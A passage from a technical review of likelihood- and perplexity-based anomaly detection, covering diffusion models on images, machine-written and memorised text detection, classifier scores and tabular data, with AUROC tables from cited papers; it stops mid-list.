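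The AUROC of 0.941 is hard to believe, because Goodier and Campbell's plot for the CIFAR-10 model shows a larger error for photographs than for house numbers at every noise level, which means a lower likelihood for the photographs. They may have treated higher likelihood as the sign of unfamiliar data, in which case the usual AUROC would be 0.059, close to what Heng and colleagues found. They give no AUROC for a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the case where correcting for complexity tends to fail.

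### Scoring reconstructions

Other detectors ignore likelihood and check how well a model can rebuild an image. An autoencoder, for example, squeezes an image into a short code and tries to recover the image from it. If the code is too short, it fails even on familiar images, and if the code is too long, it can copy anything. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, noted that noise can do the job of the short code, with the advantage that its strength can vary after training. Their method has four steps:

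1. Add noise to the image at 100 different strengths.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise from each copy. This takes 5,050 network evaluations in total.
3. Compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways, by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, the distance between features from AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet.
4. Express each of the 200 results in standard deviations from the mean for familiar images, and average them.

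The AUROCs below include a plain autoencoder for comparison:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Autoencoder | Diffusion, squared error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |
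| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |

The combined score worked whether the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN or the reverse. Measured by squared error alone, though, the model rebuilt house numbers better than the photographs it had trained on, so much of the success on this pair comes from the classifier's features. On six kinds of medical images, such as chest X-rays and head scans, the combined score never fell below 0.993, while Glow's likelihood went as low as 0.549. Graham and colleagues consider the method too slow for self-driving cars but possibly fast enough for hospitals.

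Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why squared error can invert. Suppose the model is the best possible denoiser for its training data. At any noise level,

average error on unfamiliar images − average error on familiar images = difference in difficulty + mismatch.

The difficulty of a dataset is the error that remains even with a denoiser designed for that dataset. The mismatch is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser, and it cannot be negative. If the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise than the training data by more than the mismatch, their total error is lower and they look more familiar than the training data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity for likelihood has the same form, with entropy in place of difficulty and KL divergence in place of mismatch, so replacing likelihood with squared error does not remove the original problem.

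Inversion can occur even between datasets of the same dimension. Javid and colleagues consider familiar data on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data on a third sheet halfway between them. Under heavy noise, the best denoiser cannot determine which sheet a familiar point came from, so it outputs a position near the middle, which is nearly correct for every unfamiliar point but wrong for every familiar one.

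The denoiser's uncertainty still shows in how much its output changes with small changes in the input. DUO measures this sensitivity in one of the network's internal layers, using 32 random changes, and adds it to the reconstruction error. *EigenScore* (2025) measures a similar uncertainty at the output. Over 12 pairs of datasets, the average AUROC was 0.897 for DUO, 0.838 for EigenScore and 0.817 for Graham and colleagues' method. However, DUO scored only 0.544 for CIFAR-100 against CelebA.

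### Scoring the path to noise

Heng and colleagues instead measure the path from an image to pure noise. Their detector, DiffPath, uses six numbers to summarise how fast the image changes along the path and how sharply the path bends, then checks whether those numbers are typical of familiar images. It needs ten network evaluations, compared with 1,000 for their likelihood estimate, and doesn't need a new diffusion model for each familiar dataset. One model trained only on CelebA's faces separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.910 and averaged 0.931 over 12 pairs of datasets.

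Their experiments also showed that resizing images can skew this kind of test. For a model that takes 64 by 64 images, CIFAR-10 pictures have to be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA pictures have to be shrunk. With a model trained on ImageNet, DiffPath separated the two datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When Heng and colleagues blurred both datasets equally, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

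Results for the same detector also vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Graham and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.979 in their own tests, 0.944 in tests by Javid and colleagues, and 0.390 in tests by Heng and colleagues. DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.979 for SVHN against CelebA in its original paper and 0.328 in the *DUO* comparison. Small differences in average AUROC are therefore weak evidence that one of these detectors is better than another.

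### Blank images, cartoons and blur

Karczewski and colleagues searched diffusion models for images of unusually high density. Ordinary generation adds a little randomness at each step. Their sampler does so only until it reaches a chosen noise level, then finishes the image without randomness. For bell-curve data, this gives almost exactly the most probable image that could have produced the noisy one. For real images it is a very effective approximation. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary completions of a noisy image had a higher likelihood than the sampler's result.

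If the sampler stops adding randomness while the noise level is high, it produces blank images. Stopping at a moderate noise level produces cartoon-like drawings with clean outlines and flat colours, and stopping at a low level produces blurry pictures. This happened with models of faces, churches and ImageNet pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images, much as draws from a bell curve in many dimensions almost never land near its centre.

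Karczewski and colleagues then blurred photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, from untouched to heavily blurred, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the image's PNG file was. Blurring affects both quantities, so the correlation among untouched photographs alone could be lower. Still, a detector that uses a likelihood threshold on such a model would accept a badly out-of-focus face more readily than a sharp one, the opposite of what a camera system needs.

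### How much photographs differ in likelihood

Guth and colleagues measured how much log-probability varies among ordinary images. Their network outputs an image's log-probability directly, at any noise level. Training fits to the data both how the log-probability changes with the image, which is the usual denoising task, and how it changes with the amount of noise. Fitting the change with noise makes log-probabilities comparable between separate clusters of images. The network evaluates 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion model would take more than three hours.

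The diffusion model assigned the most probable of the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures, in greyscale at 64 by 64 pixels, a density about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times that of the least probable. For 50,000 draws from a Gaussian in the same 4,096 dimensions, whatever its covariance, the ratio would be only about 10¹⁷⁰. The ImageNet ratio is equivalent to about 11.4 bits per pixel. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow in 2018 was 1.075 bits per value, so ordinary pictures can differ from each other in density by far more than house numbers differ from photographs on average.

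The most probable images show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and the least probable are full of dense texture. Changing an image's brightness hardly affected its probability, while raising its contrast lowered it. Both extremes appear in a finite test set because possible textured images outnumber sparse ones by a vast factor, nearly as large as the ratio between their probability densities. The probable images also had fewer directions in which they could vary, which is consistent with Kamkari and colleagues' account.

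These results contradict the assumption that real images all have nearly the same likelihood. The cancellation that makes the Gaussian annulus thin evidently does not happen in photographs, which helps explain why the typicality test is weak on single images. However, the typical-set argument is still correct that a region can have high density but so little volume that a model never generates images from it.

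The figures are a model's estimates, and Guth and colleagues cannot guarantee that they are close to the true probabilities. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports a somewhat different result for a later density model, whose most probable ImageNet pictures look sharper and whose least probable ones look blurrier. This need not conflict with Karczewski and colleagues, who compared blurred versions of the same photograph instead of different photographs. A simple picture can also be sharp, as with a crisp object on a white background.

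### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds the inversion in newer models, including the continuous flows that Bomatter and colleagues tested in 2026. Javid and colleagues found that diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, slightly better than guessing. But they got only 0.635 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, where Heng and colleagues got 0.990. All 12 of the likelihood results from Javid and colleagues lie between 0.48 and 0.76. A noisy estimate of the bound would pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so these results are weak evidence that the inversion has faded.

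Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* attributes the inversion to probability concentrating in a thin shell, but Guth and colleagues' measurements are evidence against such concentration.

Outside images, likelihood often ranks inputs in the right order. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that it ranked unfamiliar protein families correctly in eight of nine datasets, but the scores overlapped too much with the training data's for reliable detection. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), which covers scientific prediction models, the joint likelihood that a diffusion model assigned to an input and its predicted output tracked the prediction error, and more closely as training went on. *FlowGuard* (2026),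 which applies flow matching (a way of training continuous flows) to network traffic, recommends checking whether high or low likelihood is the warning sign for each dataset and model.

Fitting the model to features instead of pixels can also help. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) fits a diffusion model to features from pretrained networks. The model's likelihood detected unfamiliar data about as well as the best existing detectors, though it did poorly with features from convolutional networks.

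Path-based detectors may not work on every new generator. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) argues that models trained by ordinary flow matching send unfamiliar inputs along straight paths that look like those of valid inputs. It proposes changing the training to make the paths diverge.

Autoregressive flows have become competitive image generators again. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extends TARFlow and reports strong results on ImageNet at up to 256 by 256 pixels. As with the flows of 2018, good samples are not evidence that the model ranks unfamiliar images correctly.

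## Perplexity as a sign of abnormal text

A language model is an autoregressive density model of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually report the probability of a text as perplexity, which is low for predictable text. High perplexity can be a sign that a text is unlike the model's training data, while low perplexity can mean that a machine wrote the text or that the model has memorised it. Perplexity alone is an unreliable sign of any of these, because it also depends on repetition and on how common the words are. Comparing it with the text's perplexity under a second model, or with the text's size after file compression, often works much better.

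### What changes the perplexity of a text

The perplexity of a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) · log p(x₁, …, xₙ)).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. On average, each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 3.2 equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the text equivalent of bits per dimension.

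Replacing the third word with a rare synonym that has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 raises the perplexity to 10, although the sentence means the same thing. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of a statement correlates strongly with how often its word sequences occur in the training data. The paper therefore uses perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar a statement is when the training data are not public. This is reasonable for unfamiliar wording but less so for unfamiliar content.

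Repetition, by contrast, lowers perplexity. If the original sentence appears twice in a row, and the model gives each token of the second copy a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 1.9. Among the snippets of human writing in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), the two with the lowest perplexity were a few characters repeated over and over.

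Length matters most if a detector uses the total log-likelihood. Two texts of 20 and 250 tokens, both with a perplexity of 20, have log-likelihoods of about −60 and −749 nats. Perplexity averages over the tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. Some of the effect remains because the first few tokens have little context before them and make up a larger share of a short text.

Arora, Huang and He (2021) encountered the problem with film reviews in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They trained a language model on IMDB reviews, which are usually a full paragraph, and tested it on SST-2, whose reviews are one or two sentences long. The AUROC was close to 0 with total log-likelihood and 0.969 with perplexity.

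### The most probable text is dull

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared human writing with the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, continue the openings of web documents using several methods, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each. They then measured each set's perplexity under the same model and the share of passages that ended in a loop (a phrase repeated at least three times).

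| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable next token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search tries to find the text with the highest overall probability by keeping the 16 most probable partial texts at each step. One of its continuations, about a herd of unicorns, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable, for nearly all the phrases they tested, including randomly generated ones.

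People rarely write such predictable text for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubt that larger models trained the same way would behave differently. The most probable text is like the biased coin's all-heads sequence, which never turns up in practice. Very low perplexity can therefore be as abnormal as very high perplexity.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. A perfect model would give its own samples the same average log-likelihood as human text, but here the samples were about 0.6 nats per token less probable. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens at each step, whose tiny probabilities add up. Maximum likelihood training barely penalises the model for this. Nucleus sampling avoids most of these tokens by choosing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a fixed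 share, here 95%.

A typicality test that used GPT-2's unrestricted samples as its reference would compare text against the wrong perplexity. Nalisnick and colleagues had a similar problem with samples from image models.

### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Arora, Huang and He tested perplexity as a detector of unfamiliar text on 14 pairs of datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the familiar texts and used its perplexity as the score. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a network of similar size, to classify the same texts, and used its highest class probability as the score.

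They distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar text. In a background shift, the change is mainly in features that have nothing to do with the label, such as when a system that separates praise from criticism moves from film reviews to restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the change is in the features that determine the label, as when a news story belongs to a category that was missing from the training data. The AUROCs for some of the pairs were:

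| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | MNLI (sentence pairs, other genres) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI | RTE (sentence pairs, other sources) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
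| News, 5 categories | News, 36 other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia, 4 topics | DBPedia, 10 other topics | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and classifier confidence did better on both semantic shifts. Two semantic shifts are not much evidence, but the result makes sense because a story about a new subject in the same newspaper has mostly the same grammar and vocabulary as the familiar stories, and these determine most of its perplexity.

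The background shifts were also easy to detect. A classifier that only counts words, trained on examples from both datasets, scored at least 0.967 on all of them. But detecting them was not always useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 was 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, slightly better than its 93.8% on SST-2. A perplexity filter would have rejected most of the Yelp reviews unnecessarily. In other cases the filter would have helped. A classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on RTE, and perplexity detected that shift with an AUROC of 0.946.

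Arora, Huang and He found likelihood inversion on test sets built to expose weaknesses in models trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. One set adds the phrase "and true is true" five times to the first sentence, and the AUROC for perplexity was 0.196. In another, the second sentence is nearly a copy of the first, with one word replaced by its opposite. The AUROC for this set was 0.045, which means the altered pairs almost always had lower perplexity than ordinary ones. Arora, Huang and He classify this second set as a semantic shift, but they attribute the inversion to repetition.

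A third set, with a misspelled word in each example, scored 0.439. This is odd because a misspelling should make text harder to predict. The set may also differ from ordinary MNLI examples in some other way.

### Summaries and translations

Some language models produce an output for a given input, such as a summary of an article. High perplexity on the model's own output is an obvious warning sign, since an uncertain model will give its words lower probabilities. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this with an English–French translator and a summariser trained on BBC news.

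They compared it with a score based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network. They averaged the embeddings over all the tokens of an output and measured how far the result z was from the training data:

distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings of the training outputs. The final score subtracts the same kind of distance to a broad collection of web text. This is also a comparison of two density models, because the distance equals −2 times the log-density of a Gaussian, up to a constant. The score is therefore a log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians fitted to embeddings instead of words. The AUROCs were:

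| Task | Unfamiliar data | Output perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Summaries | News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Summaries | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Summaries | Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.845 |
| Translation | IT texts | 0.343 | 0.951 |
| Translation | Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 |
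| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.355 |

Perplexity detected stories and dialogues fairly well but was worse than guessing for CNN and Daily Mail articles and for most of the translation datasets shown. The summariser often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles. A model can easily be confident about a stock phrase like this even though it is useless as a summary.

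The embedding distance was much more reliable, except on legal texts, which no method detected. The legal texts shared 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, more than any other test set did.

Ren, Luo and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, to measure how well perplexity predicted the ratings. τ was 0.256 for BBC articles and 0.068 for the dialogues, so perplexity was least informative on unfamiliar inputs. The distance hardly predicted quality within the BBC articles (0.053), but it did better than perplexity when the researchers combined all the datasets (0.385 against 0.300). Adding the two rankings together raised τ to 0.415, so a system that decides when to withhold its output could use both.

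### A fine-tuned model against its base

Many organisations take a general language model and fine-tune it on their own documents. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the original model as the reference in a likelihood ratio:

score = log p(x | base model) − log p(x | fine-tuned model).

A high score marks a text as abnormal. Long texts and texts full of rare words have low probability under both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so these effects largely cancel. The remaining difference comes from what the model learned during fine-tuning. In the earlier ratio for images and DNA, the background model had to be trained on altered data, whereas here the base model already exists and serves as the reference. The assumption about anomalies also differs, since the base model represents human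 language in general.

With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, the AUROCs were:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
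| Ordinary Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the first result to length, though it looks like an extreme case of likelihood inversion. The newsgroup posts are much longer than the SST-2 reviews, and the table gives the total likelihood over all tokens. Using perplexity would probably have removed much of the problem without a second model. They do not report perplexity, so the table overstates the ratio's benefit.

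The ratio did worse than likelihood on text-message spam, which often contains deliberate misspellings. Such messages are improbable under both models, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the low likelihood that makes them stand out. When the researchers fine-tuned the reference model on examples of spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires knowing the anomalies in advance. Perplexity filters for chatbot prompts catch unreadable strings but miss fluent harmful text.

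Short questions are also difficult to classify. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues took versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics and law and tried to detect general questions outside those subjects. The ratio had an AUROC below 0.4 in four of six tests when they applied it to the question alone. They then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and applied the ratio to the answer, which gave AUROCs from 0.614 to 0.992. The mathematics model, for example, answered a question about whether the United States has nuclear power plants with an irrelevant calculation, which is easier to detect than the question itself.

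### Detecting machine-written text

Language models tend to write text that other language models can predict well, so a detector can treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. The main difficulty is that the detector usually does not have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but without it the combination of words is so strange that the perplexity is high and the text looks human.

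Their detector, Binoculars, divides the log-perplexity by an estimate of how surprising any continuation would be at that point:

score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity.

It uses two related models, Falcon-7B and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The numerator is the ordinary log-perplexity under the instruction model. For the denominator, the detector takes the base model's predicted probabilities for every possible next token and calculates

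−sum over tokens v of P_base(v) · log P_instruct(v),

then averages this over all positions in the text. It is the surprise the instruction model would show on average if the base model had chosen each token. After "1, 2, 3," both the numerator and the denominator are small. In the passage about the capybara, both are large. The ratio therefore cancels much of the effect of an unusual subject. The log-perplexity of that passage was 2.20, which is high, but its score was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 under which Binoculars labels text as machine-written. Human writing scores about 1 on average.

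False alarms can do serious harm, for instance if a school accuses a student of cheating. Hans and colleagues therefore measured how much text from ChatGPT each method caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%:

| Type of text | Perplexity, AUROC | Perplexity, share caught | Binoculars, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.00 | 86% | 93% |
| News | 0.99 | 65% | 95% |
| Student essays | 1.00 | 78% | 98% |

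Perplexity has a nearly perfect AUROC but misses about a third of the machine-written news at this strict threshold. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The news test included 2,500 human articles, so a rate of 0.01% means that none of them crossed the threshold. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%, or roughly one in 800.

Binoculars detected 89.57% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection, but only 54 of 129 (42%) that Hans and colleagues generated in March 2024 with prompts from the same collection. It detected 125 of 129 answers from Google's Gemini Pro. The version of GPT-4 may have changed between the two tests, but Hans and colleagues do not explain the difference.

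An earlier study found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of the essays in a similar collection, and correcting their grammar did not change this figure.

Famous texts are a clearer weakness. Hans and colleagues scored 11 that models have probably memorised, and Binoculars labelled three of them as machine-written:

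| Text | Log-perplexity | Binoculars score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.760 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 0.810 | Machine |
| Passage from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 0.845 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 0.917 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 0.989 | Human |
| An unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 1.010 | Human |

Memorisation lowers the cross-perplexity too, so the ratio corrects for some of it. "Blowin' in the Wind" has a very low perplexity but is still narrowly classified as human. The correction was too small for the Constitution, where the actual words were even more predictable than the models' overall predictions implied. Hans and colleagues point out that a language model could well produce memorised texts, so flagging them may be acceptable in a search for plagiarism, but it would be harmful in a tool that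 judges who wrote something.

Binoculars does not detect abnormal text in general. Sequences of random tokens score about 1.35, even higher than human writing, because no trained model is likely to produce them.

### The effect of post-training

Companies turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Binoculars formula suggests why this matters for detection. Its denominator is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the base model, so long texts sampled from Falcon-7B's full range of predictions should score close to 1, as human writing does. The detector can only detect text that is more predictable than this, either because post-training has narrowed the range of answers or because the sampling method leaves out improbable tokens.

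Results from other detectors fit this explanation. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often classified text from base models as overwhelmingly human, but not text from instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, conclude that the detectors respond partly to traces of instruction tuning rather than to machine writing as such. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied in grammar and meaning.

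*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on how predictability varies within a text. Its accuracy was 97.33% for a base model and 100% for versions with certain kinds of post-training. The whole experiment used 600 texts, so this difference is a handful of texts at most. The results also show that a trained detector can recognise text from a base model if it has seen examples.

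Post-training makes machine text easier to detect, but it can also lead detectors to mistake careful human writing for machine text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that 74% to 98% of the text from commercial models of 2025 had a lower perplexity than the median text by a professional writer, at matched length. A detector that relies on predictability will therefore classify the most polished human writing as machine-generated. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest public detectors wrongly flagged 71% to 98% of formal essays. The nominal rate presumably applies to a broader mix of human writing, so it is a poor guide to the risk for any particular kind of writer. The paper argues that fine-tuning a detector mostly amplifies a measure of predictability that the underlying language model already contained.

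The scoring model does not have to be new. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used five models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that they still give machine-written text lower perplexity than human text. But in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found that training-free detectors were highly sensitive to the choice of scoring model, and that both training-free and trained detectors became unreliable with unfamiliar generators or small changes in style.

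*kNNProxy* (2026) reports a better result from adjusting the scoring model to imitate the generator. Simple scores, such as the average rank of each token among the model's predictions, poorly distinguished text by modern closed models from human text, but Binoculars with an adjusted model had an average AUROC of 0.990. Adjusting the model requires sample text from the generator, and a detector with an AUROC near 1 can still miss many generated texts at a strict threshold, as the results for plain perplexity on news showed.

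### Detecting memorised text

A language model may reproduce parts of its training data word for word, which is a problem if those data include private information. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether low perplexity could reveal such passages in the output of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They generated 200,000 passages in each of three ways: with no prompt, with no prompt but more randomness at the start, and with short openings taken from the web. They ranked each set by several scores and inspected 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked passages for each score. To confirm matches, they searched the web and worked with OpenAI to check the training data.

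Searching by perplexity alone mostly turned up passages that were predictable for other reasons. Many repeated a phrase such as "I love you" over and over, and others contained trivial sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the log-perplexity by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard file compressor. Repetitive passages compress to a small size, so dividing by that size raises their score and they no longer stand out. A passage stands out if GPT-2 predicts it easily but zlib cannot shrink it much. The score for images that subtracts compressed size rests on the same idea.

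The number of memorised passages among the 100 inspected was:

| Score | No prompt | More randomness | Web openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Compared with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Comparing with the compressor removes the effect of repetition, but common texts such as software licences and news headlines remain because the compressor contains no information about the world. A smaller language model has also learned many common texts but has less capacity to memorise rare ones. The comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13 random-looking strings, such as unique identifiers, while the comparison with the compressor found one. The lower-case comparison favours text with unusual capital letters, such as headlines and error logs.

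Across all the scores and prompts, Carlini and colleagues found 604 memorised passages among the 1,800 they inspected. Some contained the names, addresses or phone numbers of private individuals. The table gives the share of top-ranked passages that were memorised, not the share of all memorised passages that each score found.

A text's perplexity can also be compared with the model's own uncertainty. According to *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), the log-perplexity of a long text that a model generates should be close to the average entropy of the model's predictions, much as a long run of coin tosses falls in the typical set. Under Llama 3.1 8B, excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had log-perplexities several standard deviations below their average entropy. The average entropy for the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits per token, so the model usually gave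 one token nearly all the probability. Both books are famous and probably occur many times in the training data, and the effect would be much weaker for rarer texts.

Membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in the training data at all, is far harder. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) notes that perplexity produces many false alarms in this task because some texts are predictable whether or not the model was trained on them. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) adds that large models are usually trained on each text only once or a few times, so most texts leave little trace.

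Even fine-tuning data are hard to recognise in this way. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.553 to 0.592 for the plain loss (the log-perplexity). Comparing the loss with compressed size raised them only to 0.562 to 0.604, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, both scores identified less than 3% of the training texts. The compressor worked much better for Carlini and colleagues because they could pick the most extreme cases out of 200,000 passages, while membership inference has to classify every text.

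## Density estimation in anomaly detection and safety since 2018

After 2018, most research on detecting unfamiliar images moved away from density models of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* attributes this shift to the failures of likelihood and says that researchers mostly turned to scores computed from trained classifiers. Density models still work well on tabular data and on features from pretrained networks. But neither density models nor classifier scores directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar, so anyone who bases a safety argument on either has to state which anomalies the argument covers.

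### Scores from classifiers

A neural classifier turns an image into a list of features, then turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016, uses the highest class probability. The energy score uses the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all classes, which is low if no class has a high logit.

Other detectors use the features. One measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the nearest training images. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together, to find how far the image's features are from the nearest class average. If the classes share one covariance matrix, this method is Bishop's rule with a Gaussian for each class, applied to features instead of pixels.

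Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods under one protocol, tuning them on outliers kept separate from the test outliers. They divided the unfamiliar images into a near group, which resembles the training data, and a far group. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
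|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH (alters features before computing logits) | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

No method was best everywhere. ASH had the highest scores in this table on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10.

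The main comparison includes no detector based on pixel likelihood, so estimating the gap requires results from other studies. The diffusion likelihood that Heng and colleagues tested scored 0.521 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-group pair. The flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained in 2026 scored 0.105 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a far-group pair. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, but the difference is very large.

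Classifier scores can invert too. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict patients' survival from medical scans. For most changes in scanner settings, familiar scans received more abnormal energy scores than unfamiliar ones. This happened because the survival model gives familiar scans strongly negative logits, which produce abnormal energy scores.

### Tabular data

Likelihood has detected anomalies best in tabular data. Kim and colleagues trained detectors on half of the normal rows in each of 47 datasets and tested them on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. NICE, an early constant-volume flow, had the highest average AUROC of the 14 detectors, at 0.858, and the next best scored 0.836. NICE did better overall than RealNVP, a more complex flow. It also did better than the typicality test, so unusually high likelihood is probably not a common sign of anomalies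 in these datasets. Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximize its average AUROC on the same datasets, which gave every detector an advantage it would not have in deployment.

A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is difficult. Kim and colleagues therefore count an inversion only if two conditions hold:

- The share of other detectors that beat the flow is greater than β.
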